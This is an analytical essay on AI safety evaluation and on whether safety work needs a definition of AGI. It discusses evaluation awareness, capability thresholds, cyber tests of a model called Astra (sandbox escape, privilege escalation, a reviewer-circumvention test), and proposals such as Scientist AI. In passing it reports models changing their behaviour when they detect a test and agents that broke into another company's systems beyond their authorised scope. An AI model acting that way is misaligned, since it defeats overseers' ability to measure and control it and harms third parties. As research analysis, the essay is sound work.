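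*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model that knows it is being tested may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it realises that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Studies cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) found that the effect differs between models in both size and direction, so testers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. There may also be several kinds of evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models and concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind they measure.

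Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest looking for suspicious patterns of answers, as examiners do with pupils who fail easy questions and pass hard ones. In their statistical model, the probability of a safe answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is how safely the model tends to behave, $b$ is how hard the question is to answer safely, and $a$ is how sharply the question separates models. With $\theta = 1$ and $a = 2$, a model should answer safely about 98% of the time when $b = -1$ and about 12% of the time when $b = 2$. If it often does the reverse, something is probably wrong. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and had to be extremely cautious, but only about certain kinds of request. The method caught at least 80% of these cases, at the price of flagging 10% of honest models. These were models obeying a crude instruction,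 however, and one that had learned to adjust its behaviour by itself might be harder to catch.

A definition of intelligence wouldn't stop models from recognising tests. Volkswagen's cars needed no intelligence to cheat on emissions tests, only software that detected the test and reduced pollution while it ran. Investigators already had a clear idea of pollution, and they exposed the cheating by measuring exhaust on the road. For AI, it would help more to make tests resemble ordinary use and to check how models behave after release.

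### Asking a model about its values

Psychologists often measure people's values with questionnaires, and researchers have given such questionnaires to language models too. In 2024, Paul Röttger and colleagues examined this practice with the Political Compass Test, which asks people how far they agree with 62 statements. Most earlier studies had forced models to choose one of the four permitted answers. Röttger and colleagues found that models often took a different position when they could answer freely, when the statement was paraphrased, or even when the instruction to choose an answer was reworded.

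Aadesh Salecha and colleagues found another problem in the same year, using a standard personality questionnaire. The more questions a model saw at once, the more agreeable, outgoing and calm its answers became, apparently because it detected that its personality was being assessed. GPT-4's answers shifted by 1.2 human standard deviations, equivalent to 18 points on an IQ scale. People also try to look good on questionnaires, but few change their answers that much within a single questionnaire.

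Newer models may be more consistent. Mazeika and colleagues found very consistent preferences in 2025, but they used only one format, repeated choices between two events. Format can matter more than content. In the study of 56 benchmarks, sharing a format predicted agreement between two tests about twice as strongly as sharing a subject.

A questionnaire is valid for people because researchers have checked the answers against how people behave. Someone who claims to be conscientious is, on average, more likely to turn up for work. Until somebody establishes a similar link between models' answers and their behavior, the answers are mainly evidence of how models respond to questionnaires.

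### Testing conduct without a theory

So far, most problems with safety tests have come from scoring rules, test formats, vague words such as "bias", and models that recognise when they are being tested. Very few have come from the word "intelligence". This favours the view that researchers can test how models behave directly, without defining intelligence.

Some tests of conduct do work fairly well. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both measure whether a model will help with harmful requests, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between them. Despite AgentHarm's faults, its results correlated with those of a separate test in which users try to trick a model into helping with forbidden requests. Wang, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for the models' general knowledge, though with only 19 models it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.97.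 Each of these tests measures a narrow kind of behavior that people can judge by looking at what the model did.

In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more reluctant to do without a theory. He distinguishes conceptual rigor (clear ideas) from operational rigor (systems that perform reliably), and thinks modern AI has advanced mainly through the operational kind. But he argues that concepts determine what counts as evidence and progress, so without a clear notion of intelligence, evaluations risk splitting into separate programmes whose results don't build on each other. Safety tests have split in much this way, but clearer ideas of bias or harm would do more to reunite them than a clearer idea of intelligence.

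Testers need to measure a model's abilities, if only to tell whether it can't do something or won't. They can measure one ability at a time. If an agent fails at a harmful task, they can give it a harmless task with similar steps. If it succeeds at that one, it probably didn't fail the harmful task for lack of skill.

The harder problem is that any test covers only some situations. For Task Reliability this is manageable, because developers can watch a system in ordinary use and correct it when it goes wrong. Testing Takeover Avoidance the same way would mean giving a system a real chance to seize power, which nobody can do safely. Developers have to infer how it would act from its behavior when less was at stake, when it was perhaps less capable and may have known it was being tested. To trust that inference, they need some account of how training shapes a model's behavior in new situations.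 Mitchell might call such an account part of a theory of intelligence, but it wouldn't have to include a definition of human-level intelligence.

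## Can safety work do without a definition of human-level AI?

The best reply to Mitchell is that AI safety can work without a definition of intelligence. A city can limit the lead in its drinking water without defining health, because people know what lead does. Similarly, an AI system does harm through its actions, which depend on its abilities and on how it tends to use them. If engineers can describe and test for dangerous abilities and bad conduct, they don't have to ask whether the system is intelligent, let alone as intelligent as a person.

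The leading developers already work roughly like this. They have written capability thresholds, under which they must add safeguards once a model has a stated ability.

### Breaking into well-defended computers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for each danger it tracks. A model at the High level makes an existing kind of severe harm significantly more likely, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A Critical model could bring a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent", so OpenAI must also have safeguards in place while developing it.

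In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company decided that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at this level. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks that use known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI made a second test from 20 recently revealed serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

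Experts then tried Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. When the browser opened a web page Astra had prepared, the page's code escaped the compartment meant to contain it and ran commands on the computer. On the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user account to full control. These results are alarming regardless of how intelligence is defined.

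The threshold is still vague, since one browser and one operating system may or may not be "many" critical systems. But vagueness is much less of a problem if people start being careful before they reach the threshold, and OpenAI didn't have to settle the question before acting. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said only that the company could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and it reached its firm verdict more than three weeks later.

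OpenAI also tests what the model does with its abilities. In one test, an automatic reviewer refuses to let the model run a command. The model can stop or look for a safer way, but it fails if it tries a similar command again or exploits a weakness to get round the reviewer. Astra never tried to get round the reviewer. To score this test, OpenAI has to know what the model was allowed to do.

The weaker part of the arrangement is that OpenAI judges itself. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI's own leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Under the framework, the verdict reflects "holistic judgment" as well as test scores. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly,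 stays more protective than the rival and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI decides whether those conditions hold. Aguilera Briones remarks that a safety standard is suspect if the firm it regulates wrote it, however good its technical content. That is a serious complaint, but defining AGI would not fix it.

### Weapons and research

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 applies two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers abilities relevant to making existing weapons, and CB-2 covers novel ones. OpenAI also separates known threats from new ones, but is more specific about who gets the help. A model reaches its High level if it gives meaningful assistance, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables a novice with a basic technical background to create a known threat. A model can reach its Critical level by enabling an expert to develop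 a highly dangerous new threat.

Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It bases this largely on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. According to Anthropic, these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce human experts.

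This is sensible as long as the earlier verdict was right, but mistakes can carry over from one model to the next, and the earlier verdicts weren't easy to reach. Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5 (2026) concluded in June that without safeguards that model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, yet still placed it below CB-2. Two careful people could read the same results and disagree about that placement, but their disagreement would be about weapons and attackers, and they wouldn't need to mention general intelligence.

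Anthropic's other threshold concerns AI research. If models did most of the work of improving models, abilities and dangers might appear faster than anyone could test for them. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers", and that the company's internal measures don't show that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

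METR (2026), an outside group, also had access to Opus 5.5 for ten working days and gave the model five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR asked whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic. It also asked whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own verdict. But METR says its work wasn't meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold, and Anthropic had a chance to review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

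The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained about the same threshold two months earlier in *Claude Opus 5*. Anthropic's tests of autonomy were "fully saturated", meaning models already scored too high for the tests to tell them apart, so he thought the company was "going on vibes". The public may not see all the evidence. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic supplied a private document with some results of its internal monitoring. That is better than nothing, but readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as Anthropic's.

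### What does "twice as fast" mean?

Nobody can measure "a twofold acceleration" in the pace of development without first deciding what quantity to track, even though the phrase sounds far more precise than "human-level intelligence".

One could ask researchers how much faster they work with AI. In a post that wunan quotes in *wunan's shortform*, the researcher Hjalmar Wijk pointed out that heavy users of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, had reported a median speed-up of 2 and a mean above 3. If five people report 1.5, 2, 2, 2 and 8, for example, the median is 2 and the mean is 3.1, so the group passes a threshold of 2.5 only if one uses the mean. Wijk also suspected that the self-reports were inflated, and heavy users are unlikely to be typical of the whole staff.

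Even accurate reports wouldn't settle the matter, because people working faster isn't the same as research going faster. If AI makes a share $f$ of the work $s$ times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Suppose researchers spend half their time writing and analysing code, and the other half waiting for experiments to run. If AI made the code work three times as fast, the research as a whole would go only 1.5 times as fast. Even if AI did the code work instantly, the research would go only twice as fast. So a company could have an AI that programs better than anyone in the world and only just reach the threshold, unless the AI also reduced the number of experiments needed.

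One could instead measure results, such as how many points a year the company's best model gains on an index of capabilities. Then someone has to say how much of the gain is due to AI:

$$\text{acceleration from AI} = \frac{\text{pace observed}}{\text{pace there would have been without AI}}$$

If the index rose by 10 points last year and 20 this year, the pace has doubled. But the company also hired more people and bought more chips. If the index would have risen 16 points with those additions but without AI, then AI accelerated progress by a factor of 20/16, or 1.25. If it would have risen 11, the factor is about 1.8. Nobody observes that figure, since no company runs a second copy of itself without AI.

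How long the change has to last also matters. One way to meet OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is to produce an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3 in about four weeks, a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI rightly calls this a "lagging indicator". A company that waits for several months of evidence will already have had the dangerous ability for that long. The other way is to have a "superhuman research-scientist agent". That could give an earlier warning, but it again requires deciding which humans the machine has to beat.

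The question is at least narrower now, because an AI company employs research scientists and knows roughly what it pays them, so it can compare a machine with them far more easily than with humanity in general. The problem with the index is more awkward for those who say that safety needs no measure of intelligence. Claiming that research is producing better models faster requires a measure of "better" across many tasks, and any such measure has most of the problems of general benchmarks. For instance, if models become too good for the tests, their scores will level off and progress will seem to slow.

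So this threshold relies on something close to general ability, while the one for cyberattacks doesn't. Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers that avoid the index, such as a model completing a several-week software project on its own, or AI systems substantially automating over half of AI research. The first is fairly easy to check, but the second again requires someone to decide how to divide research into parts and count them.

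### Dangers that aren't on the list

Testing an AI for a list of specific abilities works better for a narrow machine, whose designers know what it is for, than for a general one, which may have abilities that nobody thought to test.

OpenAI deliberately keeps its list of fully tracked dangers short. A danger qualifies only if it meets five conditions: the ability could plausibly lead to the harm, someone can measure the ability, and the harm would be severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In April 2025, only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement met all five.

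Together, these conditions exclude a lot, though each is reasonable on its own. Harm that builds up slowly may not qualify, however large it becomes. A danger that nobody yet knows how to measure doesn't qualify either, even though it could be just as serious. OpenAI put a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help, and its ability to undermine safeguards, in a separate group for further research, partly because some of these threats weren't well enough understood. It removed persuasion from the framework and handles it through its usage policies and other work.

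Dangers can also come from combinations of abilities. A model that can't find unknown flaws in a bank's software might look harmless on a test of software exploits. But if it is very good at talking to people, it could telephone an employee, pretend to be from the IT department and ask for a password. OpenAI mentions attacks of this kind under "long-range autonomy", one of its research categories. The worry is about the combinations its staff haven't thought of, and there are more of those when a system is more general.

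An agreed definition of AGI would not fill the gaps. Even if everyone accepted Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains, a developer could not tell from a model's score of 85% whether it could trick bank staff into giving it access. The score could still be a reason to test the model more closely, because a model that is suddenly better at almost everything has probably acquired some dangerous abilities too. A rough measure of breadth is enough for that purpose. OpenAI's framework already does something similar by covering every frontier model the company plans to release and any agent that substantially extends what its systems can do, whether or not anyone has a specific danger in mind.

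Testing how an AI behaves also helps, because a rule such as "stay within your authorised scope" covers actions that nobody listed in advance. In 2026, while people still disagreed about what AGI meant, OpenAI's agents went well outside their authorised scope during a cyber evaluation and broke into another company's systems.

### A contract that depended on AGI

Aguilera Briones thinks the lack of a shared definition of AGI is a serious problem, but not for research on how systems behave and what risks they pose, which "proceeds without the label". The label matters when something such as a payment or a legal duty depends on it. The best-known example is OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest early investor. The terms have changed several times.

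| Terms | What decided whether AGI had arrived | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| Original partnership | OpenAI's board, using the charter's definition | Microsoft's licence, which excluded AGI |
| 2023, as reported by The Information | Systems able to earn about \$100 billion in profit | Microsoft's access to new technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it | The end of OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft, and of Microsoft's access to research methods if that came before 2030 |
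| April 2026 | Nothing, as far as the payments are concerned | The payments run until 2030 whatever OpenAI builds |

Under the original version of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, OpenAI decided when to declare AGI and also stood to gain from the declaration. Bostrom joked to TRT World that in practice AGI is the level at which OpenAI "chooses to cut its contractual obligations with Microsoft".

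The reported \$100 billion profit test removed the vagueness. That figure was roughly the most that OpenAI's early investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive, so the test made sense as a way to ensure that they got their money back. But it doesn't work as a test of general intelligence. Narrow products like the iPhone can earn billions, and if five companies had machines that could do any job, competition might push prices so low that none of them ever made \$100 billion.

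In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to let a panel of experts judge whether AGI had been reached. That dealt with the conflict of interest, but the announcement didn't name the panel's members or the standard they would apply. Six of the researchers quoted in this debate could easily split three to three, as much over the definition of AGI as over the machine itself. The agreement also lowered the stakes by letting Microsoft keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI.

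The amendment of April 2026 went further and made OpenAI's payments independent of its technical progress, with a cap on the total. So when OpenAI's president announced AGI in September, the announcement did not change what Microsoft would be paid. The companies never agreed on what AGI is. They were able to specify a date and a sum of money instead, because their real disagreement was about who would get the profits and for how long.

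### Definitions in law

Legislators can't always do without a definition, since they may want a rule that applies only to powerful systems. Pei Wang told TRT World that it is "simply impossible" to write a regulation that fits all the definitions of AGI.

The European Union's AI Act avoids the term "human-level AI" and instead regulates "general-purpose" models, which it defines as showing "significant generality" and able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. This is about as vague as the definitions of AGI, so the European Commission's 2025 guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can produce language, or make images or video from text. A model trained with that much computing only to play chess wouldn't count.

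The Act also imposes extra duties on models that pose a "systemic risk", and presumes that a model does so if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. For language models, a common estimate is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each piece of text and $D$ is the number of pieces it trained on. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion pieces, which gives $3.8 \times 10^{25}$, well above the line. DeepSeek's V3 came out a few months later. It uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion pieces, which gives $3.3 \times 10^{24}$, well below it. Yet V3 matched or beat the larger model on many benchmarks.

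The threshold is easy to apply, but it is only a proxy for ability, and it becomes less accurate as developers learn to do more with less computing. The Act therefore lets a company argue that its model is less capable than the computing suggests, and lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold. Companies above the threshold must contact the regulator first, and people who have examined the model can then correct the result. This puts precaution ahead of a final judgment, as OpenAI did in August when it said it could not rule out the Critical level.

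On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company can appoint an auditor without knowing whether it has built a super intelligence, so the unclear term in the title does little harm here.

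The American and Chinese governments had agreed a few days earlier to hold regular talks. Washington calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and says both sides accepted the term. Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement. Diplomats can discuss accidents and emergency contacts under either name. But if the two governments ever agreed that neither country would build a superintelligence without the other's consent, each would need to know which machines the agreement covered. A limit on the number of arithmetic operations or a list of forbidden abilities would define that better than the word "superintelligence".

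## Would a different target make AI systems easier to align?

Capability thresholds determine which systems need safeguards, but they leave developers free to choose what to build, and most of the leading companies have chosen AGI. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers would choose better goals if they gave this one up. (One of the sixteen authors is Margaret Mitchell, a different researcher from Melanie Mitchell.)

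A shared goal can affect what people build by determining which projects win funding and which results count as success. *Unsocial Intelligence* argues that shared measures become entrenched once institutions organise their work around them, as happened with university rankings. A ranking that rewards universities for rejecting applicants gives them a reason to attract applicants they will reject. Similarly, an AI company with a team for each part of an AGI test will probably keep working on those parts, even if the test turns out to be poor.

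### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six traps in choosing research goals. They claim that talk of AGI makes these traps worse, not that it created them.

"Supercharging bad science" means testing ideas too vague to be disproved. For example, researchers have said that a model has "imagination" because it can link objects in a picture to their wider context, without checking whether this resembles human imagination. "Normalized exclusion" means leaving out the people a system will affect, experts from other fields, and universities that can't afford the computing.

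"Generality debt" is the habit of relying on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what the system is for. The name comes from technical debt, the shortcuts in a program that create more work later. An engineer can test a lift under normal operating conditions, but a system meant to work in any environment has none. This matters for alignment because developers who haven't decided whether their chatbot is a medical adviser can't easily tell whether its medical advice is a malfunction.

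The other three traps are more closely connected with values. In the "illusion of consensus", people assume they share a goal because they use the same word. Two managers might both support building AGI, but one imagines an office assistant and the other a machine that sets its own research agenda. They may discover the difference only when they have to decide what the system may do without permission. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to hiding this kind of disagreement, not to contested concepts themselves. They cite scholars who think that disagreement about privacy is useful because it lets the concept adapt to new technology.

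"Presuming value-neutrality" means treating a choice about values as a technical one. *Unsocial Intelligence* explains why this is easy to do with intelligence. Philosophers call intelligence a "thick" concept, like "health", because calling people intelligent both describes what they can do and praises them for it. So anyone who decides which abilities count as intelligence is also deciding which abilities are worth having. If a definition of AGI excludes physical tasks, for instance, a company can meet it without building anything that helps a plumber.

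Even a scale meant only to help people communicate can favour one kind of future. Google DeepMind modelled its Levels of AGI on a scale for self-driving cars, which engineers introduced to make discussion clearer. Critics of the driving scale found that it promoted automated cars as the future of transport. A city that made it easier to get around by improving its buses would make no progress on that scale.

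*Unsocial Intelligence* applies the same criticism to the definition of intelligence as only skill at achieving goals, whatever the goals are. Researchers who accept this definition may build machines that pursue their designers' goals efficiently but can't question them. They could instead try to build machines that help people decide which goals are worth pursuing, and that sometimes refuse. Neither option is obviously safer. A machine that can refuse might protect people from a cruel owner, but people who worry about an AI takeover fear a machine that rejects its owner's goals. The definition also doesn't determine what developers build, since many accept it and still train their chatbots to refuse harmful requests.

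In the "goal lottery", luck or incentives lead people to adopt a goal that has too little merit. The name echoes the "hardware lottery", the idea that neural networks succeeded partly because the available chips happened to suit them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give two examples: OpenAI's focus on economically valuable work, and the pursuit of top benchmark scores, which bring money and prestige even when they predict little about performance in ordinary use. They are also wary of ARC-AGI, Chollet's set of puzzles. It offered an alternative to the usual research, but they think publicity has made it another benchmark on which people pursue high scores.

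This trap is the most worrying for alignment, because a company can sell a machine that does more work much more easily than one that is more restrained. It also limits what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues can achieve. If incentives determine the goal, a company that earns money by replacing workers will keep building machines that replace workers, whatever researchers call them.

They recommend more specific and more varied goals, and a larger role for the public and other disciplines in choosing them. They also consider the reply that researchers should improve the definition of AGI rather than drop it, and admit that they can't rule out a version that avoids the traps. But they think the word has attracted too much hype, and that people who want AGI as a goal usually want a single vision for the whole field, which leaves little room for variety.

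If researchers do need one goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". This goal is better than AGI but no clearer. If a user who is trying to give up gambling asks an assistant to place a bet, the assistant still has to decide whether to place it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would leave disagreements about what the goal requires to democratic deliberation. That may be the right way to settle them, but changing the target doesn't settle them.

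### Fast specialists

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing AGI as a target with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). The researchers, who include the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, define SAI as the ability to learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills.

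Goldfeder and colleagues go further than Chollet and deny that human intelligence is general at all. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he is bad at chess compared with a program that runs on an ordinary computer. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little of any of these and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

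A small example shows how tiny that share is. A grid of 5 by 5 squares, each black or white, can show

$$2^{25} = 33{,}554{,}432$$

different pictures. The number of ways to sort those pictures into two groups is $2^{33{,}554{,}432}$, which has about ten million digits. Most of these ways follow no pattern, so to learn one, a person would have to memorise over 33 million separate answers. But hardly anybody would want to learn one. What matters is which tasks are useful, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave "utility" undefined, saying that the choice of definition makes little difference to their argument. For alignment it makes a great deal of difference, because whoever defines utility decides what the machine is for.

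Specialisation would remove some dangers. A system that can only predict the shapes of proteins can't manipulate a guard or break into a bank, so even a badly chosen goal would do limited harm. Its developers also know what a correct answer looks like. Goldfeder and colleagues want separate AIs for folding proteins and folding laundry, partly because a system that does both will probably do each less well.

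SAI, however, is any system that can quickly become a protein specialist, and by definition it can also become better than any human at fraud. Faster learning would also make safety tests go out of date sooner. Suppose a model fails a hacking test but could pass after 10,000 hours of practice. Even if it practised day and night, the result would stay valid for more than a year. If it needed only 10 hours, the result could be wrong by the next morning. Goldfeder and colleagues don't discuss alignment, so they don't say how testers should deal with this.

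### Machines that complement people

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson is more concerned with who benefits. His paper *The Turing Trap* (2022) distinguishes AI that automates what people already do from AI that augments them by letting them do new things. When machines replace workers, the workers lose bargaining power, and wealth and political influence pass to whoever owns the machines. The trap is that people who have lost their power can no longer change the arrangement, or make the owners keep a promise to share the gains.

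He also thinks that imitating people is unambitious. If Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had automated all the work of his day, the ancient Greeks would have had unlimited clay pots and horse-drawn carts, but no modern medicine. Yet technologists like to copy human abilities because they know it can be done, and managers like to cut labour costs because those are usually their biggest expense. Neither has to pay for the damage that unemployment does to a town, so the market encourages too much automation.

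Building AI that augments people would serve the ideal of Social Judiciousness, because the owners of powerful machines would still need other people. But it doesn't address a machine's own goals or prevent misuse, since a tool that makes a chemist more productive can also help someone poison people.

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) objects that the distinction between automation and augmentation is vague and that researchers have done little to test it. It attributes the incentives for automation to an economic system much older than the Turing test, and questions why people accept the automation of factory work but protest when office work is automated.

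I think the vagueness is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use augmentation as a design goal. Suppose a program lets each translator do five times as much work. If lower prices triple the demand for translation, the number of jobs falls by 40%. If demand grows eightfold, the number rises by 60%. The program is the same in both cases, so its designers can't tell from its features whether it will augment translators or replace them. In Brynjolfsson's own example, jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, but the number of pilots increased because demand for flights grew even more.

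### Understanding without goals

Bostrom and Russell fear machines that pursue goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) instead propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions about it without trying to change anything. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and "affordances", meaning ways to act. The Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would have no goals, and its only action would be to report probabilities.

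A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A program that only estimates the chance that a photograph shows a cat doesn't prefer any answer. But if its developers penalise it twice as much for missing a cat as for a false alarm, it prefers false alarms to misses, so a routine design choice can give a system a goal.

The Scientist AI would have one part that proposes theories and another that uses them to answer questions. If $D$ is the data, $X$ the question, $Y$ a possible answer and $T$ a theory, then

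$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\, P(Y \mid X, T)$$

The system combines the predictions of every theory, weighting each prediction by how probable the theory is. The better a theory fits the data and the simpler it is, the more weight it gets.

For example, suppose a company wants to release a new chemical into a river, and two theories fit the evidence. One has a probability of 0.7 and predicts a 1% chance of serious harm. The other has a probability of 0.3 and predicts 80%. Together they give

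$$0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.247$$

A system that trusted only the likelier theory would report a risk of 1%. If the rule is to block anything above 5%, only the averaging system would block the release. Bengio and colleagues would use the Scientist AI this way, as a guardrail that checks the actions other AI systems propose.

If the Scientist AI worked, it would remove the danger that most worries Bostrom and Russell, since a machine without goals has no reason to seek power or deceive. It would also treat "someone wrote this" and "this is true" as separate claims, so it wouldn't simply repeat human errors and lies. Leike and Hutter's results are also encouraging, since a bad starting assumption causes a predictor to make only a limited number of errors, but one of those errors could be approving a catastrophic action.

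Someone still has to specify what the guardrail should treat as harm and how much risk is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues say that nobody seems able to write down the difference between right and wrong without listing every case. Their system would consider many interpretations of an instruction, which helps when the wording is unclear. But when people understand each other and still disagree about what is harmful, averaging their views is a moral choice, and so is deciding whose views to include.

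Bengio and colleagues also concede that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent. The user would write a program that asks it what somebody with a certain goal would do next, carries out the answer, reports the result and asks again. The goal would be in that program, but the program and the Scientist AI together would behave much like any other agent. Bengio and colleagues propose using a second copy of the Scientist AI to refuse dangerous questions, which protects people only if whoever runs the system leaves that copy switched on.

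Even honest predictions can influence events. If the system forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen if it didn't exist. The system then couldn't steer events by choosing its forecast, but a forecast that leaves out its own effects could be badly wrong once people read it.

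Competition may be the biggest obstacle. In a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would outcompete systems that only give advice, because customers want things done and because an agent can choose for itself what to learn next. A traveller, for example, would rather have a flight booked than be told how likely it is to suit her. Bengio and colleagues largely accept this economic argument. They say that rivalry between companies and countries already favours more autonomous systems, and that the only solution is international coordination. They hope governments will find it easier to agree on limits if a safer kind of AI offers most of the benefits.

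The Scientist AI was also mostly a plan when it was described. The proposed methods had worked only for small theories in particular fields, and the short-term plan was to adapt existing language models.

### Two properties out of three

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, describes AGI as combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). He would prohibit systems that have all three at or above the top human level, and instead build "Tool AI" that lacks at least one. For example, a program that bids in auctions is autonomous but narrow and not very intelligent, a small language model is general but not very intelligent, and AlphaGo is highly intelligent but plays only Go.

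To keep developers from combining all three properties, Aguirre proposes legal limits on the computing used to train and run AI systems, strict liability for harm from systems that do combine them, and lighter rules for companies that can show their system is weak, narrow or passive. He thinks people could get almost everything they want from Tool AI, though he accepts that some cures for diseases would arrive later.

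This would avoid the hardest case for alignment, a system too capable to control and too independent to supervise, and would give researchers more time. But a system with two of the properties can still do a lot of damage. A general and highly capable system that only answers questions could help someone design a weapon, and Aguirre expects Tool AI to bring problems with manipulation and lost jobs. He compares AGI to a pet tiger and a tool to a chainsaw, which is still dangerous.

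He says that many of the risks of AGI would remain even if engineers solved alignment, because a perfectly obedient AGI could give a few companies or governments enormous power. So someone could want a different target for reasons that have little to do with alignment.

Aguirre admits in a footnote that the three properties are hard to keep apart, since raising one very far tends to raise the others. It may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He mentions training systems that have limited ability to plan or that avoid questions about what to do. He also expects limits on computing to get harder to enforce as chips become cheaper. "High" autonomy is no more exact than "human-level" intelligence, but that matters less to regulators who set limits well below that level.

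### In defence of the human level

People are the only known example of general intelligence, so researchers who aim at human-level AI at least know that their goal is possible. Brynjolfsson, who wants them to aim elsewhere, grants this and also says that specialised systems tend to fail when something unexpected happens, which is when human-like intelligence does best.

Some narrow jobs may need broad abilities. A safe driver, for example, has to know that a child may run after a ball and that a police officer's signal overrides a traffic light. Aguirre makes a similar point about self-driving cars, though he is arguing for narrower AI. Generality can also help with alignment, since a language model can usually infer what people mean. In March 2025, Aguirre called the systems of the time "something of a sweet spot" because they understood what people want but couldn't yet plan elaborate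 deceptions. The claim about deception seems less certain after the incidents of 2026.

The broad goal has also guided a lot of successful research. DeepMind set out "to solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else, and in the process it built AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Goldfeder and colleagues use AlphaFold as their best example of specialisation, and Aguirre notes that training AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4. An organisation pursuing general intelligence can therefore produce excellent narrow tools, but those tools needn't resemble AGI.

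Success with one goal doesn't show that everyone should share it. Most researchers neglected neural networks for decades while companies invested in expert systems, programs that follow rules written by specialists. Neural networks survived because a minority kept working on them. That history is a good reason for the field to pursue several goals, and AGI could be one of them.

### Is a sharper target safer?

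A clearer target would not necessarily be safer, though critics who complain that AGI is vague often seem to assume it would. A target can define ability clearly without specifying any values. Two systems that learn new skills equally fast get the same score on Goldfeder and colleagues' measure, even if one is learning to detect fraud and the other to commit it.

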